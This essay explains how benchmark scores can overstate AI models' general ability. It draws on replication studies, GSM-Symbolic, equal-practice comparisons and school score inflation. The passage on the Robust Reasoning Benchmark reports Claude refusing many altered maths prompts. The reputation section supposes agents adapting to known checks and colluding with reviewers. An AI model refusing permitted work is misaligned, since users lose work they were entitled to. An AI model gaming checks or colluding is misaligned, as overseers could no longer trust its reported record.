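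Every program did worse on the new images, but the rankings barely changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best program dropped from 83% to 72%.

Luck in the choice of images could not explain such large drops, because the new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and a margin of error of about one point. Developers might have tuned their programs to the old images, or the new images might have been slightly harder. Recht and colleagues reasoned that tuning would have made later programs lose more, since their developers had had more time to adapt to the test, but later programs lost less. On CIFAR-10, the best program fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much weaker one that used an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

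A drop measured in points tends to be smaller near 100%, so this comparison makes the later programs look slightly better than they should. If the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution, both drops correspond to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations. Equal shifts are still good evidence against tuning, because we would expect them if the new images were harder by the same amount for every program. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images they had collected.

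A score can poorly predict accuracy on new material and still rank agents correctly. But testing agents on new questions of the same kind can't show whether their ability is limited to that kind.

Checking the training data for test questions has the same limitation. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can find copies and close paraphrases, but a model can also prepare for a benchmark by training on tasks that don't overlap with any single item.

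### Old problems with new details

Another method is to take a known problem and change details that shouldn't affect how to solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, and turned them into templates. They made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, then tested 25 language models.

Most models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, although GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did almost as well on the new versions. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were imitating solutions from their training data.

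They also noted that one model's accuracy varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of new versions, and another's by about 15. Luck alone could produce that much variation. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The variation still shows that a model may solve one version of a problem and fail another.

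Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, they found a statistically significant change for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the result in half of the remaining cases. Struggling with large numbers is a real weakness, but it doesn't show that a model memorised the original problems.

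With only 100 original problems, the comparison could easily miss a real drop of a few points. In the 2024 study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals. If each model were equally likely to do better on either set, at least 21 would favor the originals less than once in 2,000 times. But the models all answered the same problems, so one shared cause, such as larger numbers, could have affected most of them.

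The result for irrelevant clauses has changed more. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their version, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses. The models' accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945. On those problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

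Many of the rejected clauses might reasonably change the answer. For example, one said that three of a player's baskets were later counted as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. Improvements in the models can't explain why the drop disappeared, because the GPT-4o tested was the version available when the original paper came out. But a second language model that did the same check kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so the two often disagreed about which were irrelevant. A language model may also label a clause ambiguous because the model itself would misread it, and the check would then remove some of the problems that best reveal the weakness.

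Recent tests of other changes suggest that weaker models still do much worse when a problem is altered. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME mathematics contest problems in 13 ways. Most leading models coped well, while open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude was an exception among the leading models because it refused many of the altered prompts. Refusals lower a score but don't measure mathematical ability. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) reports that in an earlier test in Bangla, irrelevant details lowered scores by up to 41 points for ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and by 14 to 20 points for reasoning models.

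A model's knowledge can also depend on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a model during training to test whether a fact it could give in one format soon became available in others. This happened for 72.3% of the facts tested with multiple-choice questions, but only 31.9% of those tested with sentence completion. A score in one format can therefore overstate how well the model would answer users who ask in another way.

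The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats a drop in a model's score on altered problems as a sign that its reasoning is not consistent enough to trust. This is a weaker conclusion than that the model can't reason, and it holds only if the new version is no harder than the old one and has the same clear answer. Testers can check both conditions by giving the two versions to people who know the subject.

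### Preparing every model equally

Testers can also let every model practise for the test before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 language models. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks in training, but not the test questions themselves, for example by adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes doing something similar openly, by selecting the training documents that most resemble benchmark examples.

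Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. They fitted each model's accuracy $A$ to the equation

$$A = \alpha\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, $c_e$ is the level at which models start to beat guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. The lead was 7 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K.

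They then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead almost vanished.

Two further experiments support the explanation that the newer models had practised more. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice material to only some copies of the older models, those copies gained a similar lead, which disappeared once all the copies had practised. On ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that originally did not ask models to choose a lettered option, the newer models had no clear advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU. Practice with the format would produce this pattern, but memorising the questions probably would not.

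It is less clear that the newer models led in mathematics only because they were familiar with the test. Working through 600,000 problems may teach a model some mathematics. If so, practice would erase the lead by giving the older models the same ability, even if it was also useful elsewhere. One could check whether the ability is general by testing the older models, before and after practice, on mathematics unlike the practice problems.

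Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they trained every model on that benchmark's practice set. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well two benchmarks' rankings agreed. It is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. With the training, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of model pairs in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

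The practice could have created this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by how well they predicted recent web text before the practice. For models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings ($\tau = 0.78$), so the practice seems to have revealed a difference that was already there.

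The method has practical limits. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, some companies don't let outsiders train their models, and many new benchmarks have no practice set. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) also found that a small model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which of four sets of 1,000 examples they trained it on.

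Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with an answer. The model practises first on that example and then on the test questions, without their answers. It attempts each question many times and gets a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Every model gets the same chance to practise, which helps keep the comparison fair, and scores were almost as high on test questions that the researchers had left out of the practice.

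They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. These versions led the original by 27 points on average in published results, but by almost nothing after equal practice. A version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept a consistent lead, which fits the earlier evidence that copying worked solutions can transfer real ability. The experiments covered small models, mostly from one family, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

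Testing models after equal practice shows what they could do after training, but many users want to know what a model can do today. A company should prefer the ranking after practice if it plans to adapt a model to its own work, and the ranking before practice if it will use the model as it comes.

*GDPevo* (2026) tests whether agents learn something from practice that carries over to new tasks. An agent gets five practice tasks in a simulated business and then five new tasks in the same business. Each practice task involves some of the business's rules, and the new tasks combine those rules differently. If the practice tasks showed the whole procedure, an agent could improve by reusing a template. If they were unrelated to the new tasks, an agent's failure to improve would not show that it could not learn.

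### What a common factor shows

Researchers also look for general ability in a table of many agents' scores on many benchmarks. They usually calculate the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for as much of the variation between agents as possible. If it accounts for most of the variation, agents that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

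In Zhang and colleagues' study, the first component accounted for 70% of the variation before the models practised and 86% afterwards. Among models from the Qwen family alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. Models trained with more computation scored higher on this component. The researchers conclude that one underlying factor dominates what these models can achieve after practice.

A large first component doesn't show that the factor is general ability. The following figures apply the variance model to twelve benchmarks.

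| Case | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of the first component | Share of the average that reflects general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General variance 4, local variance 12, independent local parts | 0.25 | 31% | 80% |
| The same, but local parts with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.63 | 66% | 38% |
| General variance 36, local variance 12, independent local parts | 0.75 | 77% | 97% |

The first component is twice as large in the second case as in the first case because the same narrow preparation raises scores on all the benchmarks. Most of the 24 benchmarks in the study were multiple-choice tests, so their shared format might explain part of the common factor, although equal practice should have reduced this effect.

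The third case uses the same benchmarks as the first, but its agents differ more in general ability. The models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. If most of the agreement came from large models beating small ones, it would be little help in choosing between two leading models of similar size.

A common factor also need not correspond to any single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed this out about intelligence tests in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each benchmark draws on a random half of them. Any two benchmarks then share about 25 of their 50 skills, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With 24 benchmarks, the first component accounts for about 52% of the variation, even though there is no general ability.

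A user may be able to predict performance on a new task from a common factor without knowing what causes the factor, as long as the task resembles the benchmarks about as much as they resemble one another. The user can't rely on it in the same way for a very different task, such as a month-long project when all the benchmarks take minutes.

### Score inflation in schools

Schools have dealt with this problem for decades. Daniel Koretz, an American researcher on educational testing, compares gains on tests that have consequences for schools with gains on tests that nobody prepared for.

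Koretz, Linn and colleagues studied a large school district that had switched to a new mathematics test (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, 1991). In the first year, third graders' average score fell by about half a school year, but within four years it had returned to its old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, which scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when schools were preparing for it.

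The first drop could have occurred because the new test was harder or used a different scale, but that can't explain why pupils later did worse on the old test. The simplest explanation is that teachers had switched from preparing pupils for the old test to preparing them for the new one, while pupils' general mathematical ability hardly changed.

Koretz and Barron (1998) examined Kentucky's state test, which brought schools rewards or penalties. Over four years, the state's pupils gained roughly four times as much in mathematics on this test as on a national test that had no consequences for schools. If both tests covered the same mathematics, about three quarters of the gain was specific to the state test. Part of that share could also have been real learning of material that the national test left out.

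Koretz explains this with a vocabulary test. A test of 40 words can estimate a vocabulary of thousands, as long as nobody teaches those 40 words specially. If a teacher does, pupils may get full marks after learning at most 40 words. Their answers are honest, but the score no longer shows how many other words they know.

Schools and AI developers can both use a second test that nobody prepared for. Giving every test-taker the same preparation is much easier with AI systems, because a tester can copy a model and train the copy, while nobody can give a whole school district another year of identical lessons. Narrow preparation is also a bigger concern for AI testers, because a developer can prepare a model for hundreds of benchmarks at once.

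### Is preparation legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice" and is acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers train models to answer questions because they want them to do it well. But the researchers also show that comparing models can be misleading when some have had more of this training than others, even if the training is a good way to improve a model.

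Koretz and colleagues draw similar distinctions between ways of raising school test scores. Spending more time on teaching, or teaching better, raises scores by raising ability, while cheating raises them without raising ability. Moving lesson time from untested topics to tested ones benefits pupils if the tested topics are more important. Otherwise, their scores rise while they lose knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

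How much preparation distorts a comparison depends on how much of the user's work resembles the test. Suppose an agency tests two translators on a contract. Ana would score 74 on any kind of text. Jon would score 70 on most texts, but he has practised contracts and scores 82 on them. If contracts make up a share $s$ of the agency's work, Jon's average quality is

$$70 + 12s$$

He is a better translator than Ana for an agency where contracts make up more than a third of the work, and a worse one otherwise. If contracts make up a fifth, his average is 72.4, which is lower than hers even though he beat her by 8 points on the test. His preparation is equally legitimate in both cases.

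The objection to preparation is therefore strongest when a developer presents a score on a narrow test as evidence of general ability. It is much weaker when the test covers most of what users need, as a good driving test does. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the exact topics and formats secret until the test, or by choosing them at random from everything users care about, so the only way to prepare is to learn the whole subject.

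### Reputation for one kind of work

A reputation system could also keep a separate score for each kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for markets where AI agents do software work. Each agent would have one "reputation card" for debugging, another for security audits and so on. Each card would give more weight to recent work and to thoroughly checked results, so a result reviewed by an expert would count for more than one checked by an automated scan.

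In their example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits, 85% of them successful according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably rank the first agent higher. The proposed system leaves out the debugging records and ranks the second agent higher.

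Splitting a record by kind of work bases each score on fewer results, so the more narrowly a system defines each kind, the more its scores depend on luck. The newer agent's 85% on 30 audits has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the other agent's score on 500 debugging tasks.

Ignoring the debugging record is also a mistake if general ability matters. In the variance model, scores in each domain have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the correlation between two domains is 0.25, knowing an agent's exact score in one reduces the uncertainty about its score in the other only from 4 points to 3.9, so a client loses little by ignoring it. If the correlation is 0.8, the uncertainty falls to 2.4 points. A better system would estimate these correlations from agents that have worked in both domains, and rely less on the debugging record as evidence from security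 audits builds up.

Chishti and colleagues have not tested their proposal in an experiment, and they list several unsolved problems. There is no agreed way to measure how thorough a check is. Agents may adapt to known checks, so a domain needs new test tasks from time to time. Agents and reviewers may also collude, which the researchers would discourage by assigning reviewers at random.

A new agent has no cards. Chishti and colleagues suggest that it could put down a larger deposit, start with tasks where it can do little harm, or complete demonstration tasks. An experienced agent that moves into a new kind of work has the same problem, but its record in related work could give clients a reasonable first estimate.
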